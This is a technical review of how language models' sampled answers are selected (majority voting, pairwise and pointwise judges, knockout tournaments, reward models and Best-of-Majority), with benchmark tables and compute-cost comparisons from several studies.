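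The gains also depend on problem difficulty. The benchmark has 60 AIME problems and 196 HMMT problems, which were harder for both generators. At N = 64, the judge's lead over majority voting with QwQ-32B was 12 problems: one more from AIME 2024, one fewer from AIME 2025 and 12 more from HMMT. With DeepSeek-R1, the lead was one problem on AIME and seven on HMMT.

Guan and Du tested every sample count N from 1 to 16 with their five prompted verifiers, using two generators on five tasks. In eight of the ten generator-task pairs, the tournament matched or beat both majority voting and pointwise approval by the same verifiers at every N. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro on supplying legal chess moves and GPT-5.2 on choosing strong ones.

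They report that the gap widened with N in several cases, including Gemini on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPT-5.2 on legal chess moves. The table gives the results they list for the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Task | Generator | Voting, N = 8 | Tournament, N = 8 | Tournament, N = 16 | Coverage, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
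| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 66.0 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 65.6 |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 65.7 |
| HLE | GPT-5.2 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| Chess, legal moves | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Chess, legal moves | GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 70.0 | 72.3 | 81.0 |

At N = 8, the gain over voting ranges from −0.3 to 17.3 points. To estimate the uncertainty, Guan and Du recalculated each gain on 10,000 random resamples of the problems. The 95% interval lay above zero in six of the eight rows. The exceptions were Gemini on AIME and on legal chess moves, where voting already got nearly everything right. The intervals are wide; for GPT-5.2's gain of 12.9 points on HMMT, the interval runs from about 4 to 22.

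Going from 8 to 16 candidates raised the tournament's accuracy by 2.0 points on average, more than luck in the draw would usually produce. In six of the eight rows, the tournament with 16 candidates was more accurate than the best of five random brackets with eight.

A tournament format alone doesn't guarantee a gain over majority voting. Guan and Du's version with five general verdicts per match did worse than voting in six of the ten combinations of generator and task. With Gemini's candidates on HLE, for example, it scored 43.3% against 48.0% for voting. With GPT-5.2's candidates on legal chess moves, however, it beat voting by nine points.

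### What curve do the points support?

The next table uses PairJudge RM's results to show how many points the judge and majority voting each gained, on average, per doubling of N. It uses the same averages over three generators as before. The first row for each benchmark divides the change from N = 1 to N = 16 by four, because that range covers four doublings.

| Benchmark | Range of N | Voting, per doubling | Judge, per doubling | Gain over majority, per doubling |
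|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 to 16 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | 16 to 32 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | 32 to 64 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 1 to 16 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 16 to 32 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 32 to 64 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each time the sample count doubles, the judge's accuracy rises by less than it did the time before. Its lead over majority voting still grows, because voting's gains shrink faster. On MATH-500, the last doubling raised the judge's accuracy by about half as much as the previous doubling did; for majority voting, the figure was about a quarter.

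The MATH-500 measurements in the last column all fit a gain that starts at zero at N = 1 and grows by 0.7 points with each doubling of N. There are good reasons not to treat this pattern as a law or use it to predict a gain of about 7 points at N = 1,024.

The formula is almost certainly wrong for small N. With two candidates, voting is no better than a single sample, so the judge's gain over voting equals its gain over a single sample. For one question, that gain is (2c − 1)p(1 − p). If c is 0.7 and p(1 − p) averages 0.1 over the benchmark, the gain at N = 2 is 4 points, whereas the formula gives 0.7. The true curve may well jump at N = 2, fall as voting starts to work, and rise again later. No measurement between N = 1 and N = 16 rules this out.

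The measurements are also too few and too noisy to distinguish steady growth from levelling off. With three generators and 500 questions, there are 1,500 answers at each value of N. The judge got 44 more of them right than voting at N = 16, 54 more at N = 32 and 65 more at N = 64. Suppose the true differences were 45, 57 and 63, all within three answers of the measured ones and far inside the sampling error. The increases would then be 12 and 6. If they kept halving with each doubling of N, the gain would never exceed 69 answers, and at N = 1,024 it would be about 4.6 points rather than the 7 that steady growth would give.

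A simple law relating the gain to the number of samples would be surprising, because a benchmark's gain is an average over questions that behave differently. For a question with p = 0.6, one rival answer and c = 0.7, the formula for a plain knockout gives a gain of about 14 points at N = 8 but only 1 point at N = 64, because majority voting is by then almost as accurate. If p is 0.3 instead, voting gets worse as samples are added and the gain keeps growing. How the average gain changes with N therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

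On OlympiadBench, the judge's gain over voting barely increased from 16 to 32 candidates, and most of the growth came with the last doubling. These differences are small, and the judge scored below voting in two of the nine results, so the data fit a constant gain of about one point as well as a rising one.

A better test would draw a few hundred candidates per question once, then run many tournaments on random subsets of each size, from N = 2 upwards. It would report rescues, regressions and coverage at each size. PairJudge RM would need a separate tournament for every subset, because its pairing rule depends on how many candidates in the whole pool share each answer. Its early rounds therefore can't stand in for smaller tournaments, as the early rounds of a plain knockout can.

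Between 16 and 64 samples, a trained judge's gain over majority voting grew by about 0.7 points per doubling on MATH-500. The growth on OlympiadBench was smaller and less regular. In the GenSelect results, the lead over voting stayed flat over a similar range.

### When answers can't be counted

Majority voting doesn't suit programs, since two correct ones may have few lines in common. The useful baseline for code is a single sample, and the judge's gain is the whole improvement over that sample.

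Zhou and colleagues measured a comparing judge's gain over majority voting on 192 competitive programming problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as both generator and prompted judge. The table shows the results of choosing among the 20 initial programs per problem, before their system rewrote any of them. Hidden tests showed whether the chosen program worked.

| Problems | Number | Single sample | Judge's choice | Coverage |
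|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 53 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 75 | 76% | 95% | 100% |
| Hard | 64 | 11% | 23% | 50% |
| All | 192 | 61% | 72% | 83% |

The judge's choice was 11 points more accurate than a random program, which closed half the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage. Most of that gain came from the medium problems, where the judge closed about four fifths of the gap. On hard problems it closed less than a third. Half of the hard problems had no working program. On the rest, the judge picked a working program a little less than half the time, about twice as often as a random pick would have.

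Zhou and colleagues defined the three groups using the success rates of these same 20 programs. "Medium" means that more than 35% and at most 95% of the programs worked, so coverage in that group is 100% by definition. The figures for all 192 problems don't have this limitation.

After three rounds of rewriting, the chosen program worked on 83% of problems, which equals the coverage of the original 20 programs. But by then the system was choosing among new programs, so the 83% doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

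The judge's 11-point gain is over a single sample. On MATH-500, PairJudge RM gains 16.2 points over a single sample and 4.3 points over majority voting, so the 16.2-point gain is the comparable figure.

Other tasks have better and worse answers rather than a single correct one. In the second chess task of Guan and Du, the generator suggests a move, and the chess program Stockfish rates the resulting position in pawns, the usual unit of advantage. Voting is still possible because we can count how often each move is suggested. With GPT-5.2's suggestions, a single sample averaged 1.38 pawns, the vote 1.87 and the tournament 1.98. With Gemini's, the figures were 0.02, 0.03 and 0.17.

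Guan and Du think their method helps most on this open-ended task, but the size of the tournament's lead over the vote, measured in pawns, means little. A position with a forced mate counts as plus or minus 100 pawns, so one such position among the 300 can move the average by a third of a pawn, which is more than the lead with either generator. Their 95% intervals for the lead exclude zero, so a single position is unlikely to explain it.

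Free-text answers have neither an answer key nor a program like Stockfish to rate them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, study medical and scientific questions that call for such answers. Their prompted judges check each answer separately against a list of weighted criteria written for that question, and don't compare answers with each other. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Suppose the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and −2, where the negative one describes a fault. An answer that meets the first criterion and has the fault scores (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

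Using such a judge to choose the best of several answers or to guide revisions improved the results. Zhang and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of its usefulness. They let some judges rate each criterion from 0 to 10 and limited others to "true" or "false". GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed less often with reference labels from stronger models than its true-or-false verdicts did, yet generators trained with those ratings as rewards did better in seven of eight comparisons.

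The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. If six of eight answers score 0.8, for instance, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. This experiment was about training, but ties cause the same problem in best-of-N.

In these training experiments, a larger language model graded the final answers against a list of criteria. When one model guides the answers and another grades them, part of the improvement may reflect preferences the two models share. Grading a program with hidden tests avoids this problem.

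A comparing judge may do harm where quality is a matter of opinion. Zhou and colleagues tried their full system on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and its gains seemed concentrated in fields with objectively checkable answers. In more subjective fields, the system did worse than the generator alone. They suggest that its performance in a field is limited by how well the model can compare answers there. However, the 82 questions are spread across mathematics, natural science, computing, the humanities and social science, so there are few in each, and the system also rewrote its answers. The worse results in subjective fields could therefore come from bad choices, bad rewriting or chance.

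## What makes the gains level off or reverse?

In an early test of a trained selector, accuracy rose with up to 400 candidate solutions per problem and then began to fall. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Another model of the same size wrote the candidates, and the one with the highest estimate was selected. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the scoring model rates highly, and that this risk comes to outweigh the benefit. They used 100 candidates in most of their tests, which gave most of the gain.

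### One convincing mistake is enough

Once the pool contains a few correct answers, another correct one adds little. But the risk from convincing wrong answers keeps growing with the number of samples, because the judge may pick a wrong answer even if only one is convincing.

Suppose 2% of a generator's candidates for a question are correct, 0.1% are wrong but the selector scores them above every correct one, and the rest are wrong and score low. The selector then picks a correct answer from a pool of N candidates if the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no high-scoring wrong ones. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.979^N.

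| N | Pool has a correct candidate | Pool has a convincing wrong one | Selector is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 2% | 27% |
| 64 | 73% | 6% | 68% |
| 150 | 95% | 14% | 82% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 37% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this kind of selection. Divide the possible scores into bins, from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the chance that one candidate's score lies in bin b or below, and h_b the share of candidates in bin b that are correct. If ties break at random, the chance of a right answer is

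Σ_b (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) h_b.

The expression in brackets is the chance that the highest of the N scores lies in bin b. As N grows, the highest score almost always falls in the top bin, so accuracy approaches the share of correct candidates in that bin. In the example that share is zero, so accuracy falls toward zero. If three quarters of the top bin were correct, accuracy would settle at 75%. A scoring model can therefore separate most candidates well and still fail at large N because it gives a few wrong candidates the highest scores.

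A scorer that works well on one subject can fail on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines the outputs of many verifiers, on candidates from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, picking the candidate with the highest score gave 86% accuracy with 4 candidates and 93% with 64. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, which was worse than choosing at random among the candidates that a single judge had accepted (46% to 49%).

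Comparing candidates offers no automatic protection. A wrong candidate that beats correct ones more often than not tends to win a large knockout too.

### Wrong answers that pass a test

Some selectors only accept or reject answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using programming tasks where a generator keeps writing programs until one passes a list of unit tests. A wrong program that passes is a false positive. The researchers used the short test lists of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the selector and much longer lists to determine which programs worked.

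Sampling more doesn't make the tests any stricter, so accuracy has a ceiling. Let t be the chance that the selector accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the selector returns a random accepted candidate, Iyengar's formula for the chance of a right answer is

[tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^N].

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the selector accepts at least one candidate, which soon reaches 1 as N grows.

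This ceiling can be very low when the judge is a language model. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on MATH-500 candidates. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the correct candidates and 50.7% of the wrong ones. For a question with p = 0.3, these rates give 28% accuracy with one sample, 43% with four, and at most 44% with any number.

A knockout can get past this ceiling because its survivors are checked again in every round. If ties are settled by a coin toss, the same acceptance rates correspond to a judge accuracy c of about 0.71. With independent verdicts, a plain knockout of 64 would be right about 86% of the time. But the verdicts are far from independent. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a new match or a different judge will often repeat the mistake.

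For the same reason, taking the majority of several verdicts doesn't always raise the ceiling. It helps only if it multiplies the acceptance rate for correct candidates by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine multiplied the rate for correct candidates by 1.03 and the rate for wrong ones by 1.05, and measured accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, nine verdicts cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy at N = 64 rose by 4.8 points.

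Stroebl and colleagues also found a reversal, but it depends on the penalty for false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the tests. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and no program a value of 0. With a penalty of 4 for a false positive, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. Later attempts are riskier because the easy tasks already have a passing program, and a program that passes one of the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be wrong. For some models, including the Code Llama family, this risk grew much more slowly.

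Without the penalty for wrong answers, accuracy in this procedure can level off but can't fall, because the procedure keeps the first program that passes and makes further attempts only on tasks where none has passed. Most best-of-N benchmarks have no such penalty, since they score a wrong answer the same as a missing one. In software that people use, a hidden bug may well do more harm than having no program.

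"False positive rate" has two meanings here, and a generator can have a high rate under one and a low rate under the other. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing programs is wrong when the generator is weak. Iyengar found that wrong programs pass more often when the generator is strong, at 31% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. These findings can both be true. At Iyengar's rates, if the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%, and all correct programs pass, then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

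### Flat curves for scoring models

Liu and colleagues found that, with most scoring models, accuracy stops improving before N = 16. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with candidates from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose single-sample accuracy is 42.0%.

| Selector | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | Change, 16 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 49.2 | 49.8 | −1.8 |
| SkyworkRM | 51.4 | 51.0 | 51.0 | −0.4 |
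| EurusRM | 55.2 | 53.4 | 53.4 | −1.8 |
| Pair-Preference | 48.0 | 47.6 | 49.0 | +1.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 49.5 | 50.1 | 49.2 | −0.3 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 51.0 | 51.0 | 50.2 | −0.8 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 55.2 | 57.0 | 56.2 | +1.0 |
| RLHFlow, Llama data | 55.5 | 56.8 | 56.0 | +0.5 |
| Majority voting | 57.0 | 58.8 | 58.8 | +1.8 |
| PairJudge RM | 61.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | +4.6 |

All eight reward models beat a single sample, but five did worse with 64 candidates than with 16. The largest drop, 1.8 points, amounts to only nine questions. Across all three generators, accuracy fell in 11 of the 24 pairings of reward model with generator and rose in 13. The average change was −0.1 points, so the curves are better described as flat than falling. Over the same range, majority voting gained 1.9 points on average and PairJudge RM gained 3.3.

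Reading candidates in pairs is evidently not enough to prevent a decline in accuracy. Pair-Preference reads them in pairs, as PairJudge RM does, but outputs scores without first writing out a check. With candidates from the 70B Llama model, its accuracy dropped from 64.0% to 60.2%, the largest fall of any reward model on MATH-500.

The selection rule affects whether accuracy keeps rising with more samples. The clearest evidence comes from a pointwise critic that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison. When they picked the candidate it rated most likely to be correct, accuracy fell from 78.6% at N = 16 to 77.8% and then 76.4% as N grew. When they used the same critic only to remove candidates and let the rest vote, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.2% and then 78.6%. A single overrated wrong answer can be enough to make the highest-score pick wrong, but a vote can still be right despite a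 few such errors.

### When the candidates no longer fit in one prompt

A selector that reads many candidates at once has a further limit. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's entry in the second AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, a contest for models with strict time limits. The team trained a version of GenSelect on 566,000 examples in which QwQ-32B picked a correct solution from a list of 2 to 16. The time limits kept this selector out of the winning entry, so its results come from separate tests.

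The selector reads up to 16 solution summaries per prompt, each at most 2,048 tokens long. For larger pools, Moshkov and colleagues drew subsets of 16, ran the selector eight times and took a majority vote over the winners. With a 14B model as both generator and selector, the results became unstable above 32 candidates. The researchers attribute this to the candidates no longer fitting in one prompt, but a prompt holds only 16 summaries, so each selection already leaves out half of a pool of 32.

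If the subsets are random, a correct answer could lose because it appears in too few prompts. A lone correct candidate among 64 would appear in two of the eight prompts on average, and in none 10% of the time. Even a perfect selector would usually choose it only about twice, so a wrong answer that won three other prompts would beat it. In a pool of 32, the correct candidate would appear in four prompts on average. A tournament avoids this problem by showing the judge every candidate at least once.

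### Does majority voting overtake a judge?

In *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, Song and Zhu (2026) report that a model reading the candidate answers could beat majority voting with five samples or fewer, but lost its advantage with more samples. They tested five Qwen models on 60 AIME problems, from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-Max, which they put at about 200 billion parameters. Each model wrote 21 solutions per problem and also chose among the solutions from each model, without special training as a judge.

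Their measure of the advantage is a slope. For each sample count, they averaged over the selectors and fitted a line through the five generators:

selector accuracy = α × voting accuracy + β.

The slope α was above 1 at five samples or fewer and dropped below 1 at about 12. That drop does not mark the point where voting becomes more accurate, because the comparison also depends on β and on how accurate voting is. With α = 0.8 and β = 10 points, for example, the selector scores 42% when voting scores 40%, but 58% when voting scores 60%. The measured accuracies do favour voting at larger sample counts. Averaged over sample counts from 15 to 21, even Qwen3-Max choosing among its own answers scored slightly below voting.

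The design of the test makes such a result likely. The selector was given a list of the different answers without their counts, and the counts are the information that improves with more samples. The list also got longer. Suppose a generator gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of 12 wrong answers 5% of the time. Five samples produce about three different wrong answers on average, and 21 samples produce about eight. The chance that the correct answer is on the list rises only from 92% to almost 100%, so the selector's task gets harder overall. Meanwhile, the majority vote becomes nearly certain to be right.

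To explain the crossover, Song and Zhu propose as a general rule that, with a large enough budget, a fixed language model can't increase the rate at which performance improves with more computation. Their informal argument from information theory is that processing a set of candidates can't add information that was in neither the candidates nor the model. This doesn't show that majority voting must beat a judge, because voting also processes the candidates, and it discards their reasoning, which a judge can read.

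A judge trained to compare solutions would probably not lose its lead over majority voting at 12 samples. PairJudge RM reads the full working, and its pairing rule gives some weight to how many candidates share an answer. On MATH-500, it was still improving faster than voting at 64 candidates. The trained and prompted judges in other studies also kept a lead at 16 or 64 candidates. Voting could more plausibly overtake the judge on individual questions where the correct answer is already the most common, because with enough samples it beats a plain knockout with a fallible judge. Those questions may be too few, or the sample counts too low, for this to show in a benchmark average.

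### Combining votes with judgment

Majority voting and trained judges fail for different reasons, so it is natural to combine them. Cobbe and colleagues did this by letting several of the highest-scoring solutions vote. The critic that removes candidates before a vote also combines the two methods.

In weighted voting, an answer's total is the number of candidates that give it times their average score, so a single outlier score has little effect in a large pool. But a common wrong answer can still win. If candidates with the correct answer score 0.9 on average and those with a popular wrong answer score 0.5, the wrong answer wins when it is more than 1.8 times as common as the correct one.

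Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that weighted voting can fail even with perfect scores. Suppose 10% of candidates share an answer that deserves a score of 1, 40% share an answer that deserves 0.5, and the rest deserve 0. The 0.5 answer gets twice the total score of the best answer and wins the vote. The counterexample requires partial credit, because perfect scores would always be enough if every wrong answer deserved 0.

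Their own method, Best-of-Majority, uses counts to decide which answers are eligible and scores to choose among them:

1. Group the candidates by final answer.
2. Drop every answer whose share of the candidates is below a threshold.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest average score.

The threshold drops rare answers because their scores can be badly wrong even when the scorer's average error is small. Suppose the mean squared error over the generator's answers is 0.001. The score of an answer that makes up one in 1,000 candidates could then be wrong by a full point, which is the whole scale. For an answer that makes up a tenth of the candidates, the error can be at most 0.1. Choosing the highest score from a huge pool selects the rare, badly scored answers, and the threshold removes them. In the example with one convincing mistake per 1,000 candidates, a threshold of 1.5% would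 remove that mistake from almost any large pool.

The method comes with a guarantee for questions that have one correct answer. If the threshold is three quarters of p, then

chance of failure ≤ e + 2√(m/p) + (5/p) e^(−Np/32),

where m is the mean squared error of the scores and e is the error on the correct answer's score. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks, so the bound never gets worse with more samples. By contrast, Di and colleagues prove that when a selector simply takes the highest score, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to √(Nm) until it reaches a constant. They also show that no selector can improve on the error terms of their bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

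The bound is too loose to predict results at ordinary sample counts. With p = 0.3, the last term alone is about 9 at N = 64, which is no constraint on a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. With m = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the bound is about 12% plus e. Choosing the threshold also requires knowing p, which differs from question to question.

Di and colleagues tested the method using Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate answers and a 7B reward model for mathematics to score them. They drew 2,000 candidates per question for GSM8K and 500 for the other two benchmarks. The last three columns of the table show Best-of-Majority with different thresholds.

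| Benchmark | Majority voting | Highest score | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.7 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| MATH-500 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 |

With a suitable threshold, Best-of-Majority beat both majority voting and picking the highest score on all three benchmarks. But the margins are small. Its 1.0-point lead over voting on MATH-500 amounts to five questions, and its 3.4-point lead over picking the highest score on AIME amounts to one. The researchers also identified the best threshold using the test questions, and the best one for MATH-500 was among the worst for AIME. When they increased N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME, picking the highest score tended to get worse, while Best-of-Majority held roughly steady. This trend fits the theory better than any single accuracy figure does.

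Repeating the selection and voting over the winners still uses the judge's choices but reduces the effect of any one mistake. In their main tests, Moshkov and colleagues ran the selector 64 times on subsets of 16 from a pool of 64 answers. They tested four model sizes, each selecting among its own answers, on four sets of problems. The result matched majority voting in six of the 16 combinations and beat it in the other ten. The gains were 1.5 to 2.6 points on the 196 HMMT problems and 0.7 to 3.2 points on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

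### When the correct answer is rare

All of these fixes give some weight to how often an answer appears, which does the most harm when few candidates are correct. For example, 3 of 64 candidates might end in the correct answer "42", 40 in "126", and the other 21 each in a different wrong answer.

| Method | What it takes for "42" to win |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | It can't win |
| Highest score | One of the three has the highest score of all 64 |
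| Weighted voting | Its average score is more than 13 times that of "126" |
| Removing candidates, then voting | The judge keeps all three and rejects at least 38 of the 40 |
| Best-of-Majority, 3% threshold | Its average score is higher than that of "126" |
| Best-of-Majority, 5% threshold | It can't win, because 3 of 64 is below 5% |
| Repeated selection from subsets of 16 | The selector picks it in most of the prompts that contain it |

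Repeated selection loses less here than one might expect, because a random subset of 16 contains at least one of the three correct candidates 58% of the time. A very good selector could therefore still give "42" a majority. If there were only one correct candidate, a subset would contain it 25% of the time.

The AIME results show that a threshold can remove correct answers on real problems. Di and colleagues also counted how often the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring ones. It was there for 22 of the 30 problems without a threshold, but for only 18 with a threshold of 1.5%, so on at least four problems the filter had removed an answer that a good judge could have chosen. A threshold of 0.3% kept all 22, but with 500 candidates a wrong answer then needs to appear only twice to pass.

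## Is compute better spent on comparing answers or on sampling more?

Most studies give the judge and majority voting the same N candidates. This shows which method selects better from a given pool, but it favors the judge because it leaves out the compute the judge uses. Counting final answers takes almost no compute, whereas a judge has to read the candidates and usually writes out a verification before each verdict. That compute could have generated more candidates for the vote.

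### What counts as an equal budget?

Researchers measure budgets in model calls, tokens, arithmetic operations or waiting time, and the unit can change the result. Suppose a question has 200 tokens, each solution has 2,000, and the judge writes 3,000 tokens to check a pair. A plain knockout of 16 candidates takes 16 calls to write them and 15 to judge them. The last column shows how many samples a majority vote could use for the same budget.

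| Unit | Knockout of 16 | Equivalent number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 31 | 31 |
| Tokens written | 77,000 | 38 |
| Tokens read and written | 143,200 | 65 |
| Calls that must run one after another | 5 | as many as can run at once |

Each unit for measuring compute has a weakness. Counting calls ignores their length, and counting only written tokens ignores the judge's reading. Counting all tokens equally gives too much weight to reading, which is faster than writing because a model processes its whole prompt in parallel. If the judge is smaller than the generator, its tokens also take less compute.

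*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models rewrite a solution as separate steps, judge the steps, and either certify the answer or decline to give one. On 100 GPQA questions, the system wrote 44,761 tokens per question and read 71,628. A single sample took 5,284 written tokens and 795 read tokens. The system's tokens would therefore cover 8 samples if only written tokens count, but 19 if all tokens count.

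One experiment compared the system with a vote over 8 samples that answered only the questions on which the samples agreed most. Each method answered 35% of the questions. The system was right on 87.6% of the questions it answered and the vote on 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points. The system's checking therefore showed no clear advantage over voting, even under the way of counting compute that gives voting fewer samples.

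### A few compared candidates against many votes

When Chen and colleagues compare their knockout with majority voting at equal N, they caution readers about the difference in compute. With K verdicts per match, a knockout of N candidates takes N + K(N − 1) calls, which is fewer than (K + 1)N. With their mixture of Llama and Qwen models and K = 4, a knockout of 8 candidates took 36 calls and was more accurate on GPQA than a majority vote over 64 samples. With QwQ-32B and K = 2, a knockout of 4 candidates took 10 calls and beat a vote over 16 samples.

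In both cases, the knockout won with about 60% as many calls as voting. It also used fewer tokens if the average check was less than twice as long as a solution. At exactly twice the length, the 28 checks in the first case would equal 56 solutions, and the 8 candidates would bring the total to 64, the same as voting. Chen and colleagues expect that further votes would have added little, so somewhat more voting would probably not have changed the result. With Llama3.1 on its own, however, the knockout didn't consistently beat voting even at equal N.

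The results for PairJudge RM allow a similar comparison. Its tournament takes at most N − 1 calls, so sampling 16 candidates and judging them takes at most 31 calls, compared with 32 for sampling 32 solutions for a vote. The table uses the same three-generator averages as before.

| Benchmark | Judge, 16 candidates (up to 31 calls) | Voting, 32 calls | Judge, 32 candidates (up to 63 calls) | Voting, 64 calls |
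|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 70.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.8 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 33.3 |

On MATH-500, the judge leads majority voting by 2.9 points when both use the same number of samples, but by only 1.4 when both use about 32 calls. At about 64 calls, the lead shrinks less, from 3.6 points to 3.2, because voting had nearly stopped improving. On OlympiadBench, the judge is slightly behind voting at about 32 calls and slightly ahead at about 64.

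The judge compares less favorably when compute is measured in generated tokens. If each check is three times as long as a solution, using the judge on 16 candidates takes about as many tokens as 61 samples. At that similar token count, the judge would lead a 64-sample majority vote by 1.0 point on MATH-500 but trail it by 0.5 points on OlympiadBench. For the 70B generator, however, the token count overstates the judge's share of the compute, because the 7B judge needs only about a tenth as much computation per token.

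### Splitting the budget in half

Toshniwal and colleagues compared the two options directly with GenSelect. On the same compute budget, one system generated 2N solutions and took a majority vote, while the other generated N solutions and used the model that wrote them to make N selections. The table gives accuracy on their 256 competition problems.

| N | QwQ-32B: 2N solutions, vote | QwQ-32B: N solutions, N selections | DeepSeek-R1-0528: 2N solutions, vote | DeepSeek-R1-0528: N solutions, N selections |
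|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| 8 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| 16 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 84.4 | 87.1 |

Selection helped QwQ-32B at every budget, by 8, 7 and 10 problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost one problem at N = 4, then gained 4 and 7 at the next two budgets. One likely reason is that the stronger model's four solutions often agree, or their majority answer is already correct, so the selector has few mistakes to correct. A one-problem difference could also easily be due to chance.

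The two systems use equal numbers of generations but may differ in compute and running time. At N = 16, each selection takes up to 16 solution summaries as input, so 16 selections process up to 256 in total. A selection may also be longer or shorter than a solution. Toshniwal and colleagues found a modest benefit from having another model write new summaries, which can add further compute. They also point out that the second system probably takes longer, because selection can't begin until the solutions are finished.

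Selection may need less than half the budget. In their test with 64 candidates from QwQ-32B, a single run of the tournament beat voting by 3.7 points and took five selections, or 8% more generations. Running the tournament eight times took 40 selections and added only another 1.3 points.

### Why voting often beats pointwise checking at equal cost

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, found a much worse exchange rate for pointwise judges. Their judge writes V separate checks of each solution, and the solution with the highest average score wins. If writing one solution costs 1 unit and one check costs λ, then S solutions cost

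S(1 + λV) units.

Majority voting over S solutions takes S units of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to generate one solution. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems, the judge checked each solution 32 times and matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. Each check could be twice as long as a solution (λ = 2), so generating and checking one solution took 65 units. At that rate, judging four solutions would take 260 units, while voting over 16 would take 16.

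The researchers then varied both S and V and compared the methods with equal compute. Voting did better at small compute budgets and the judge at large ones. The table shows how many times as much compute as voting the judge needed to match voting and to reach the stated improvement over it.

| Model | Judge | Task | To match voting | Improvement over voting | Compute for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
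| Llama-3.1-8B | trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B | prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The judge's advantage appears at large budgets because voting stops improving, which happened at around 128 samples for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge also helped more on hard problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. A trained judge needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy. The compute formula counts only generated tokens, so it slightly favours the judge.

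These ratios may not apply to pairwise judges. A pointwise judge needs many checks per solution, partly to break ties, whereas a knockout can work with one verdict per match. If checking two solutions together takes 4 units of compute, twice as much as checking one, a knockout uses about 5 units per candidate, compared with 65 for a pointwise judge with 32 checks. The earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, in which 40 comparisons did nearly as well as 280 separate verdicts, also suggests that pairwise judging can need less compute. So do the results for Chen and colleagues' knockout and GenSelect, although those tests measured calls or generations, not arithmetic operations.

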